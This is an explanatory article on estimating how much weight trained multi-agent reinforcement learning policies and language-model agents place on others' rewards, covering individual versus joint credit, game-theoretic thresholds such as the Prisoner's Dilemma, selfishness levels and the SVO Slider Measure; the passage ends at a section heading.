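# Measuring How Much Weight a Trained Policy Places on Other Agents' Rewards

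## What the weight on another agent's reward is, and how training sets it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, its reward, after each action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. When several agents learn in the same environment, one agent's action can raise or lower the others' rewards. A trained agent may act as if only its own reward mattered, or it may give up some of its own reward to raise or lower the others'. The weight on others, written λ (lambda), is a single number that describes how the agent treats its effects on the others' rewards.

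*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) traces the idea to an altruism scale that Sawyer proposed in psychology, which runs from antagonism through pure self-interest to concern for others. It also cites economic experiments in which people raised the group's total payoff at a cost to themselves.

### A game with several learning agents

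A small video game called Coins illustrates the problem. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, trained agents to play it in pairs. The two players have different colours and move around a room where coins of both colours appear. Collecting any coin earns a player 1 point, but collecting a coin of the other player's colour also takes 2 points from that other player. In the short run, a player always gains by collecting any coin within reach, yet the pair scores highest if each player leaves the other's coins alone.

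The general form of such a situation is a Markov game, which some authors call a stochastic game. It has n agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, probabilities with which the agents' combined actions lead from one state to the next, and a separate reward for each agent at each step. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, write o_i for what agent i observes of the state and π(a_i | o_i) for its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action a_i on that observation. The policy is usually a neural network, and its parameters are the numbers inside the network that training changes. An agent's return R_i is the sum of its own rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

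R_i = r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + …

Each agent can have its own network. In *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agent i has its own parameters θ_i and its own objective, which is its expected return. In many other systems, several agents share the same network weights and behave differently only because they observe different things. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one such system, OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019. It ran a replica of the same network for each of the five heroes on its team.

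Now suppose that agent i acts to maximise something other than its own reward, namely

U_i = r_i + λ × (sum of the other agents' rewards).

An agent with λ = 0 considers only its own reward. At λ = 1 it weights each other agent's reward as much as its own, and at negative λ it is spiteful. In Coins, taking a coin of the partner's colour is worth 1 − 2λ to the agent, so it takes the coin if λ is below 0.5 and leaves it if λ is above 0.5. McKee and colleagues trained some agents with λ = 0 and others with the equivalent of λ = 1. The agents with λ = 0 quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave the partner's, and the pair's combined score stayed around zero. The agents with the equivalent of λ = 1 learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid the partner's coins, and the combined score rose markedly.

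Policies rarely pick the best action every time. The usual model of their errors is soft choice, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). An action's value is the agent's expected return, measured in U_i, after taking it. A larger β means fewer errors. Villin and Dimitrakakis apply this rule to all agents at once, with each choosing softly given the others' policies. Suppose an agent in Coins faces a single decision between taking its partner's coin (worth 1 − 2λ) and leaving it (worth 0). With β = 1, the agent takes the coin 73% of the time at λ = 0 and 27% of the time at λ = 1. With β = 5, the figures are 99.3% and 0.7%.

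A clumsy agent can look selfish. When McKee and colleagues replaced some of their trained agents' moves with random ones, the agents trained at λ = 1 became worse at avoiding the partner's coins, even though their learned policies had not changed.

### Individual credit and joint credit

Training sets λ through the score that the learning algorithm attaches to each action. In policy-gradient methods, a standard family of algorithms, the agents play an episode with the current policy. For each action, the algorithm computes ∇ log π(a_i | o_i), the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely given the observation. It multiplies this direction by a score for how well things went, averages over many episodes, and moves the parameters a small step along the result. Before multiplying, most implementations subtract a baseline, an estimate of the agent's expected return, from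 the score, which reduces noise without changing the average update.

Under individual credit the score is the agent's own return. For agents with shared parameters, and leaving out the baseline and the sum over time steps, the update is

individual credit: Σ_i E[ ∇ log π(a_i | o_i) × R_i ]

where E stands for the average over episodes. This is the form that Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora use. Under joint credit the score is the sum of everyone's returns, and it is the same for every agent:

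joint credit: Σ_i E[ ∇ log π(a_i | o_i) × (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) ]

An agent that learns to maximise U_i needs a score measured in U_i. Discounting rewards over time and adding them across agents can happen in either order, so that score is R_i + λ × (sum of the other agents' returns). The individual-credit update is the special case λ = 0, and the joint-credit update is λ = 1.

In one episode of Coins, the red player picks up a blue coin, the blue player steps left, and nothing else happens. Red's return is +1 and blue's is −2. Individual credit multiplies red's move by +1, which makes red more likely to take blue coins, and multiplies blue's harmless step by −2. Joint credit multiplies both moves by the sum of the returns, −1. Blue's step gets undeserved blame either way, but this averages out over many episodes because stepping left doesn't affect whether red takes the coin. Under joint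 credit, the blame on red's move remains because that move caused blue's loss.

The same result holds more generally. The joint-credit update minus the individual-credit update is the sum, over every pair of different agents i and j, of E[ ∇ log π(a_i | o_i) × R_j ]. On any given observation, ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own choices, so each of these terms vanishes when agent i's action has no influence on agent j's return. Only externalities, the effects of an agent's action on other agents' rewards, contribute to the difference. In a game without externalities, the two kinds of training push a policy in the same direction on average, and joint credit only adds noise.

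Joint credit is a proper gradient method for the whole team, even though each agent adjusts itself to a total that it only partly controls. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* for agents that have separate parameters and receive the same payoff. Because each agent chooses independently, the log-probability of a combined action is the sum of the agents' log-probabilities, and each agent's parameters appear in only one term. If every agent multiplies its own term by the shared payoff, the agents together take the same step that a central controller would take to raise the team's value. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) reports the same property for a different estimator, with which agents that adjust themselves without communicating still climb the global average reward.

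When agents share parameters, the individual-credit formula treats the other copies of the network as fixed while computing agent i's term. Differentiating each agent's value through both copies, as *Breaking the mold* (2024) does for two agents, gives joint credit instead.

Joint credit can also be an average. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, replace each agent's reward with the mean reward of its team. For a team of n agents, the mean is the sum divided by n, so using it instead of the sum shrinks the learning step but doesn't change the ranking of actions. In their example, visiting one location gives no reward but makes a reward r available at a second location. An agent without a team receives 0 for the visit, but an agent in a team of n receives at least r/n whenever a teammate is collecting the reward at the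 second location, so the visit is reinforced.

The cost is noise. In a large team the shared return depends mostly on what the other members did, and so it carries little information about any one agent's action. Radke and colleagues argue that this is why large teams can end up with worse policies than small ones. OpenAI Five's developers met the same problem and chose a coefficient between the two extremes. If ρ_i is what hero i earns and ρ̄ is the team's mean, the hero's training reward is

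r_i = (1 − τ) × ρ_i + τ × ρ̄

with a "team spirit" τ between 0 and 1. They ultimately wanted τ = 1, since they cared about the team's success, but found that a lower value early in training gave each hero a clearer signal for learning to fight on its own. In a second training run, called Rerun, they started at 0.3 and began raising τ to 0.8 after 13 days.

### Converting between notations

Authors write the coefficient in several ways, and the same number can mean different things in different papers.

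With team spirit τ, hero i's reward includes its own earnings with coefficient 1 − τ + τ/n and each teammate's earnings with coefficient τ/n. Dividing the second coefficient by the first gives λ = τ / (n − (n − 1)τ). For a team of five, Rerun's starting team spirit of 0.3 corresponds to a λ of 0.08. Even a hero trained with a team spirit of 0.8 counts a teammate's earnings at less than half of its own, with a λ of 0.44.

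McKee and colleagues use an angle θ, following a measure of human preferences known as social value orientation. Their agents maximise

U_i = r_i × cos θ + (mean of the other agents' rewards) × sin θ.

Divide by cos θ, write the mean as a sum over n − 1 agents, and the formula for U_i with λ reappears, with

tan θ = λ(n − 1).

Joint credit corresponds to an angle of 45° with two agents and about 76° with five. In a five-agent game, an agent at 45° has λ = 0.25. The conversion from angle to λ works for angles between −90° and 90°. At 90° the agent ignores its own reward, so no finite λ describes it.

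Villin and Dimitrakakis use λ for a slightly different quantity, the altruism level, which they divide by n − 1 before multiplying it by the others' summed rewards. In the notation used here, the altruism level equals λ(n − 1), or tan θ. Joint credit is an altruism level of n − 1. They describe a level of 1 as valuing one's own and others' welfare equally, and it gives an agent's own reward the same weight as the average of the others' rewards. If all agents have a level of −1, their weighted rewards always add up to zero.

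| Agents (n) | λ | Angle θ | Altruism level | Team spirit τ | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0 | 0° | 0 | 0 | individual credit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 27° | 0.5 | 0.67 | indifference about the partner's coin in Coins |
| 2 | 1 | 45° | 1 | 1 | joint credit |
| 5 | 0.25 | 45° | 1 | 0.63 | the others' mean counts as much as one's own reward |
| 5 | 1 | 76° | 4 | 1 | joint credit |
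| 9 | 1 | 83° | 8 | 1 | joint credit |
| 5 | −0.25 | −45° | −1 | none | a zero-sum game, if all five agents have it |

The conversions preserve which action an agent prefers, but they change the scale of U_i, which affects action probabilities under soft choice. An agent at 45° with β = 1 in the angle formula makes the same choices as an agent with λ = 1 and β = 0.71, because the angle formula multiplies both rewards by cos 45°. Comparing β across papers requires correcting for this difference in scale.

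A second complication is that λ is meaningful only relative to the reward functions r_i. In Dota 2, OpenAI's developers gave every hero on the team 5 points for a win, but gave points for gold or experience only to the hero who earned them. A hero trained at τ = 0 therefore had λ = 0 towards its teammates, but its own reward still increased when the team won. The developers also subtracted the average of the opponents' rewards from each hero's reward. This gives λ = −0.2 towards each opponent at τ = 0 and λ = −1 at τ = 1, so one policy can weight teammates and opponents differently.

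### Three meanings of "weight"

So far λ has been the training coefficient, a number in the training signal that the developer chooses directly or implies by choosing individual or joint credit. Someone who has only the finished policy can't read this number off it, and will usually look for the fitted weight, which is the λ at which the policy's choices come closest to maximising U_i. "Weight" can also mean responsiveness, which is how much the policy's action probabilities change when it receives different information about the others' rewards.

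Suppose a policy trained with joint credit in Coins has learned to leave every coin of the partner's colour. Its training coefficient is 1, but fitting λ to its behaviour shows only that λ is above 0.5, because an agent with λ = 0.6 would make the same choices. Now an experimenter changes the rules so that taking these coins no longer reduces the partner's reward. An agent that weighed up the rewards afresh would start to collect them. The policy goes on leaving them, at least until it is trained further, because McKee and colleagues' agents observe only an 88 × 88 pixel image of the nearby part of the room, which doesn't show the payoff rules. Its responsiveness to the change is therefore zero. The fit also fails under the new rules, because taking a coin is worth 1 point whatever λ is, so no value of λ explains why the policy leaves it.

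An agent that places no weight on another agent's reward (λ = 0) can still respond to information about that reward, and it has good reason to do so if the information helps it predict what the other agent will do next.

### Why the training signal does not settle the matter

Researchers need to estimate λ after training because the training coefficient may not be public, and even when it is, the policy may not have learned what the signal rewarded.

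A developer may release a model without disclosing how it assigned credit, and methods vary too much for an outsider to guess. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) surveys the methods for training groups of language-model agents. Some developers, including Kimi K2.5's, train only the agent that plans the work and keep the others frozen. Others compute a separate score for each agent or each turn, or compare the outcome with what it would have been without a given agent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a team reward plus a collaboration bonus.

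Even when the training signal is known, the trained policy's behavior may not reflect it, because gradient methods find local optima. Peshkin and colleagues describe a game in which two agents always receive the same payoff, so λ = 1 by construction. The first agent can choose a safe branch worth 5, or a risky one where the pair earns 10 if their next actions match and loses 10 if they don't. If the second agent still acts fairly randomly on the risky branch, the safe branch is better for both. Once the first agent always takes the safe branch, the second has no incentive to become more predictable. Training can stop there, and an observer would see an agent that avoids cooperation even though training rewarded only the joint payoff.

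A policy may also generalize to new situations in ways the coefficient does not predict. Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter language model, with joint credit and shared parameters. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. The algorithm adds up the rewards of all the agents in an episode and derives one score from the total, in most environments by comparing it with other attempts at the same task. It applies this score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that any of the agents produced.

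The agents became more helpful on the training tasks. The share of team episodes in which a specialist planned or offered help to a teammate rose from 10% at the start of training towards 60% near the end. Zarov and colleagues also tested saved versions of the model in games outside its training. In a public goods game, players choose how much of an endowment to put into a common pool. The mean contribution was 81% at training step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered only to 50–53% by the end of training at step 200. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout. In a stag hunt, at least six of eight players must choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while choosing the hare guarantees a smaller reward. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%.

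The public goods result is better evidence about λ than the stag hunt result. In the standard public goods game, a contribution raises the group's total whatever the others do, so an agent with λ = 1 should contribute everything, with or without punishment. In the stag hunt, an agent with λ = 1 should take the hare if it expects the hunt to fail, because choosing the stag would then help nobody. The agents' written reasoning fits that explanation, since they referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed prize but no more often to self-interest.

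One plausible reason for the gap is that joint credit never required the model to distinguish its own reward from anyone else's. The update used only the total reward, so training did not settle how the model should act when each player has a private payoff. But Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison model as a single agent on the same tasks with the same computing power, so their results don't separate how much of the change comes from joint credit from how much comes from reinforcement learning on those tasks in general.

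## What a choice in a simple game can reveal about the weight

One way to learn about λ is to give the policy a choice in which helping another agent lowers its own reward. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player with λ = 0 does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

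For an agent that also counts λ times its partner's reward, the outcomes are worth:

| The agent's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3λ | 5λ |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + λ |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 + 3λ ≥ 5, so λ must be at least 2/3. Against a defector, the condition is 5λ ≥ 1 + λ, so λ must be at least 1/4. Each threshold is the agent's loss from cooperating divided by its partner's gain. Cooperating with a cooperator loses the agent 2 points and gives the partner 3, while cooperating with a defector loses the agent 1 point and gives the partner 4. An agent with λ = 0.4 therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, because 0.4 lies between the two thresholds.

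### From one choice to an interval

Usually the agent doesn't know what its partner will do. If it expects cooperation with probability p, it should cooperate when λ ≥ (1 + p)/(4 − p), which rises from 1/4 to 2/3 as p goes from 0 to 1. An agent with λ = 0.5 could therefore cooperate or defect, depending on p. An observer who doesn't know p can conclude only that λ is at least 1/4 if the agent cooperates and at most 2/3 if it defects.

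With other payoffs, the threshold does not depend on p. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting earns a player 1 point and cooperating gives its partner 3, so the threshold is 1/3 whatever the partner does. In questionnaires built from allocation choices, the partner has no move at all.

Using several games with different thresholds narrows the interval. The table lists the agent's own payoffs in five such games. The games in the second, fourth and fifth rows come from Willis and colleagues.

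| Game | Both cooperate | Only the agent defects | Both defect | Only the partner defects | λ needed with a cooperator | λ needed with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, equal thresholds | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, low temptation | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
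| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose an agent knows that its partner will cooperate. If it cooperates in Chicken but defects in the first Prisoner's Dilemma, its λ lies between 1/2 and 2/3. But a single choice may be an error, so the experimenter needs many choices per game. Under soft choice, an agent whose λ is exactly at a game's threshold cooperates half the time, so the experimenter looks for the threshold at which the cooperation rate passes 50%.

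These numbers also assume that an agent values points linearly. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), which derives thresholds for the same three kinds of game, adds the logarithms of the two players' payoffs instead. Logarithms need positive payoffs, which the first Prisoner's Dilemma has if 1 point is added to every outcome. The linear threshold for cooperating with a cooperator is still 2/3, but the logarithmic one is log(6/4)/log(4/1), or about 0.29. An observer who assumes the wrong form of utility would therefore infer a very different lower bound on the weight from the same act of cooperation.

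### The selfishness level of a game

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, defined this kind of threshold for a whole game. They add α times total welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs, to each player's own payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. The game's selfishness level is the smallest non-negative α at which some Nash equilibrium without randomised choices maximises total welfare.

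In the first Prisoner's Dilemma, total welfare is 6 if both cooperate and 5 if one defects. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when

3 + 6α ≥ 5 + 5α,

so the selfishness level is α = 2. Total welfare includes the player's own payoff, so the modified payoff is (1 + α) × r_i + α × (sum of the others' payoffs). Dividing by 1 + α leaves the ranking of choices unchanged and gives

λ = α/(1 + α),

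which is 2/3 here. The two numbers divide the same temptation by different losses. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points. Its partner loses 3, which gives λ = 2/3, and the pair as a whole loses 1, which gives α = 2.

Some cooperative choices reveal little about the weight, as Apt and Schäfer's formulas show. In a public goods game with n players, where the group multiplies contributions by c and shares the result equally, the selfishness level is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1). With n = 8 and c = 2, the selfishness level is 0.75, which corresponds to a λ of 0.43. Agents with λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 would therefore both contribute everything.

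A low selfishness level doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) shows that the level depends only on the temptation to exploit a cooperator, so it is zero for every stag hunt. In the low-temptation Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1/3, equivalent to λ = 1/4. Two agents with λ = 0.3 can sustain mutual cooperation in that game, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because cooperating with a defector requires λ of at least 2/3. Observing both agents defect therefore would not show that λ is below 1/4.

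When players choose an amount instead of one of two actions, their choice can identify a single value of λ. Suppose two firms produce quantities x_1 and x_2, and firm i earns x_i × (15 − x_1 − x_2). If both firms have the same λ and each responds optimally to the other, each produces 15/(3 + λ). That is 5 units at λ = 0, 4.29 at λ = 0.5 and 3.75 at λ = 1, where their total profit is highest. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for this type of competition, because total profit is maximized only at λ = 1 and no finite α corresponds to that value. An observed quantity is informative about λ only if the firms are in equilibrium.

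### Minimal reward transfer

Willis and colleagues ask how much of their rewards players must give away before cooperation is in their own interest. In their basic scheme, each player keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 players. The symmetrical self-interest level, s*, is the largest share players can keep while cooperation is the best choice for everyone whatever the others do. Apt and Schäfer require only that cooperation be an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues object that players may fail to coordinate on the cooperative equilibrium, or may doubt that the others will cooperate.

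A share s corresponds to λ = (1 − s)/(s(n − 1)). Their Prisoner's Dilemma has s* = 3/4, so λ is 1/3. Their Chicken and Stag Hunt both have s* = 2/3, so λ is 1/2. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, s* is 3/5. In Stag Hunt, selfish players can cooperate if they trust each other, but the stricter condition requires a λ of 1/2, which makes trust unnecessary.

They also extend their Prisoner's Dilemma to larger groups by splitting the cooperator's gift of 3 points equally among its partners. The level s* falls to 3/5 with three players and approaches zero as the group grows. λ stays at 1/3 for every group size, because a cooperator still gives up 1 point and the others still gain 3 in total, so the fall in s* does not mean that larger groups require more altruism.

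The second measure, the general self-interest level, lets each player give different shares to different partners. Willis and colleagues compute it with a linear program that maximises the smallest share any player keeps, subject to the condition that nobody gains by defecting. In a three-player ring, where each player's cooperation benefits only the next player, everyone keeps 3/5 if they split the rest equally between the other two. If each player gives only to the one whose cooperation benefits it, everyone can keep 3/4. A test that reports one λ for all partners would not detect weights that differ between partners. For n players, the program has n × 2^(n−1) no-defection constraints, and its running time roughly tripled with each added player, reaching 86 seconds for 17 players.

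Games with many steps have no small payoff table, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates s* by training agents. The agents first trained on their own rewards, then shared more and more of them. The estimate is the largest s at which total reward was not statistically worse than the best measured. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that stop regrowing if a patch is emptied. Mean total reward was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, which puts the threshold for λ between 0.33 and 0.4. In Clean Up, where someone has to clean a river before apples grow, the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.5. These estimates come from five training runs per setting and depend on where training starts. Agents that had previously only played alone learned to cooperate at a slightly larger s.

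A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Red mushrooms reward only the eater, while green ones give a larger reward that all five agents share. Eating a mushroom makes more of its colour grow, so even a selfish agent gains from eating green ones, because it shares the reward when others eat the new growth. Agents trained without a gradual increase in the number of players did not learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms. An observer would have thought the agents that ate green mushrooms were altruistic and those that ate red ones were selfish, although both groups had trained on their own rewards.

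### Games that cannot reveal λ

If all agents always receive the same reward r, no behaviour reveals their weight on each other. The definition of U_i becomes

U_i = r + λ(n − 1)r = (1 + λ(n − 1)) × r.

When two agents receive the same reward, an agent that puts weight λ on the other's reward maximizes the shared reward multiplied by 1 + λ. This factor is positive for every λ above −1, so all such agents rank policies in the same order, and even an agent with λ = −0.5 maximizes the shared reward. With n agents, the same holds for every λ above −1/(n − 1). Soft choice, where β sets how strongly the agent favors higher-reward actions, doesn't help identify λ, because the factor multiplies β. With two agents, one with λ = 1 and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with λ = 0 and β = 2.

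The opposite case is a game in which rewards always sum to a constant K, as they do when one player's win is the other's loss. The others' rewards then sum to K − r_i, so

U_i = r_i + λ(K − r_i) = (1 − λ) × r_i + λK.

For every λ below 1, U_i is a positive multiple of the agent's own reward plus a constant, so the selfish policy is optimal. At λ = 1, the agent's own reward drops out and U_i always equals K, so every policy is optimal. Above 1, the agent prefers to lose. A policy trained on joint credit has nothing to learn in such a game because the total reward never changes.

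Most games mix the two cases. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that every two-player game splits uniquely into a common-interest part and a zero-sum part. Each player's common-interest payoff is the average of the two rewards, M = (r_1 + r_2)/2. Player 1's zero-sum payoff is half the difference, Z = (r_1 − r_2)/2. Substituting these into the definition of U_1 gives

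U_1 = (1 + λ) × M + (1 − λ) × Z.

A choice is informative about λ only if M and Z favour different actions. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator raises M by 0.5 and lowers Z by 2.5. These effects balance when (1 + λ) × 0.5 = (1 − λ) × 2.5, which again gives λ = 2/3.

### Reciprocity between selfish players

Repetition creates a further problem: players with no regard for each other may cooperate because they expect something in return. Suppose two players with λ = 0 play the first Prisoner's Dilemma over and over. Both use a strategy known as grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, for a return of 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A player who defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a return of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows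 that cooperation is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ,

that is, when γ ≥ 1/2. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the general condition, which reduces to this one for these payoffs. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) treats the discount factor as the probability that the interaction continues. On that reading, an even chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation between purely selfish players.

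Even spiteful players can cooperate this way. If both have the same λ, and it is at most 1/4 so that they will carry out the threat to defect, the condition becomes λ ≥ (2 − 4γ)/(3 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the bound is −0.76, so years of unbroken cooperation between two agents would show only that neither has a λ below −0.76.

### Choices with no future

An experimenter can remove the threat by telling the agent that a round is the last. Nothing the agent does can then affect later play, so the one-shot thresholds apply again. The announcement matters because conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium when the agent doesn't know how long the game will last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models cooperated 89–95% of the time through round 15 of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the prompts never gave the game's length. The paper withdraws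 an earlier version's comparison with the prediction for a known final round.

The agent must also have no other way to benefit later from cooperating in the last round. If the partner can identify the agent and meet it again elsewhere, or if third parties see what it did, a selfish agent still has a reputation to protect. Making the choice anonymous avoids this. The partner also should not be a copy of the same policy, at least if the agent can recognise it. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice is choosing between 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect, so it cooperates at any λ above −1.

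Telling players in advance when a game will end can change their behaviour abruptly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on 25 models in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1, stayed above 54% through round 9 and fell to 0.0% in round 10. An average over the whole game would have made it look fairly altruistic. Another group of models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in comparable experiments.

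The same drop can appear in a fitted weight. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) estimated an altruism parameter for language-model agents in a quantity game like the one between the two firms. One agent's parameter fell to zero after its opponent raised production, and cooperation resumed when the opponent cut back. In the final round, an agent chose the exact selfish best response, and its parameter was zero. The parameter fitted in earlier rounds had at least partly measured the value of keeping the other agent cooperative.

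Cooperation in a last round is harder to interpret than defection. The paper on 25 models suggests that some of them treat cooperation as a goal in itself. A simpler possibility is that the model ignores the ending. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the number of rounds was open than when it was fixed. Yet when the prompt made the final round explicit, the model kept to its usual contribution at all but one of the sampling settings. Smaller models didn't respond to the length of the game.

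A policy trained only on repeated play could make the same mistake for a more basic reason. If its observations never included a round counter, it could not have learned that final rounds are different. It may keep cooperating in a one-shot test even though it learned to cooperate purely for its own return, and an observer would wrongly infer a λ of at least 2/3 in the first Prisoner's Dilemma. A control game can expose this habit by keeping the setting the same but changing the payoffs so that "cooperating" loses the agent 1 point and gives its partner nothing. A policy that still cooperates most of the time is not responding to the payoffs, and neither is the Coins policy that keeps leaving its partner's coins after taking them has become harmless.

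## Allocation choices and the Slider Measure

In an allocation choice, one person picks a split of points between themselves and a stranger, who has no say in it. The chooser doesn't have to predict what the stranger will do and, if the choice is anonymous, can't expect anything in return.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf built a questionnaire from such choices, the SVO Slider Measure, in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (2011). Social value orientation (SVO) is a person's preference over splits between self and others. The questionnaire has six main items, each offering nine splits spaced evenly along a line between two end points. In item 4, the splits run from 50 points for oneself and 100 for the other person to 85 for oneself and 15 for the other, and one of the splits in between is 63 and 68. Each item's end points are the favourite splits of two of four ideal types: an altruist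 (50 for self, 100 for the other), a prosocial person (85 and 85), an individualist (100 and 50) and a competitor (85 and 15). The six items cover every pair of types.

To score the answers, the experimenter averages the points a person kept and the points they gave over the six items, subtracts 50 from each average and computes

angle = arctan((mean other − 50) / (mean self − 50)).

A person whose angle is above 57.15° counts as altruistic, between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic, and below −12.04° as competitive. Each boundary is halfway between the scores of two neighbouring ideal types. Murphy and colleagues advise against using the categories when the angle itself is sufficient.

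### What the angle says about λ

The nine splits in an item lie on a straight line, so an agent that maximises its own points plus λ times the other's points always picks one of the two ends. Which end it picks depends on its own loss divided by the other's gain, the same ratio as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Item | End worse for the other (self, other) | End better for the other (self, other) | λ above which the agent picks the better end |
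|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 | 0 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 85, 85 | 50, 100 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 85, 15 | 50, 100 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 1 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 0.43 |

An agent with λ = 0.5 gives up 35 points in item 4 so that the other gains 85, because 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 is more than 85 + 0.5 × 15 = 92.5. In item 6 it gives up 15 so that the other gains 35. It keeps the 100 points in item 5, because the other gains only one point for each point it gives up, and it keeps 85 in item 3. Items 1 and 2 involve no sacrifice. Over the six items it averages 84.2 points for itself and 75.8 for the other, so its score is arctan(25.8/34.2) = 37.1°. An agent with λ = 0.9 makes the same six choices and gets the same score.

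| λ | Mean to self | Mean to other | Angle | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.43 | 90.0 | 38.3 | −16.3° | competitive |
| −0.43 to 0 | 92.5 | 44.2 | −7.8° | individualistic |
| 0 to 0.41 | 92.5 | 55.8 | 7.8° | individualistic |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 28.6° | prosocial |
| 0.43 to 1 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 37.1° | prosocial |
| 1 to 2.33 | 75.8 | 84.2 | 52.9° | prosocial |
| above 2.33 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 61.4° | altruistic |

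At exactly λ = 0, all answers to item 1 are equally good under the agent's objective, so its score can fall anywhere from −7.8° to 7.8°. At exactly λ = 1, the same is true of item 5, and the score can fall anywhere from 37.1° to 52.9°. Murphy and colleagues derive the same ranges for a perfect individualist and for a person who maximises the joint total.

The angle therefore separates a self-regarding agent from one that weights others heavily, but it hardly distinguishes the weights in between. A Dota 2 hero trained with a team spirit of 0.3 (λ = 0.08) would score the same as one with λ = 0.4, and a hero trained at 0.8 (λ = 0.44) would score the same as one with λ = 0.99. The Slider angle also differs from the angle θ that McKee and colleagues used as a training reward, although both are called SVO. With two agents, λ = 0.3 corresponds to θ = 17° but scores 8° on the Slider, and λ = 0.5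 corresponds to θ = 27° but scores 37°.

Real scores fall between the values in the table. Finer differences in λ can't explain this if people value points linearly, but errors may be one cause. An agent that chose all its splits at random would average 80 points for itself and 63 for the other, which gives an angle of 22.7°, just above the boundary between individualistic and prosocial. Mistakes therefore raise a selfish agent's score and lower a generous agent's score, moving both towards the score that random choice produces.

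Another possible cause is a dislike of inequality. A person who always picks the most equal split takes 75 and 75 in item 5 and 63 and 68 in item 4, and scores 37.5°. An agent with λ between 0.43 and 1 gets almost exactly the same score, although the person isn't trading points off at any fixed rate. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to distinguish a preference for equal splits from a preference for the largest total. In these items, the most equal split lies partway along the line and the largest total lies at an end. Of 79 people with consistently prosocial answers, 54% came closer to equalising and 45% closer to maximising the total.

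The optional items can also be used to estimate λ, though their designers don't mention this. An experimenter can ignore the angle and record the item at which an agent switches from one end of the slider to the other. Because the optional items' thresholds for λ include 0.2, 0.33 and 0.6, this gives a much more precise estimate of λ between 0 and 1 than the six main items allow.

### How stable the scores are in people

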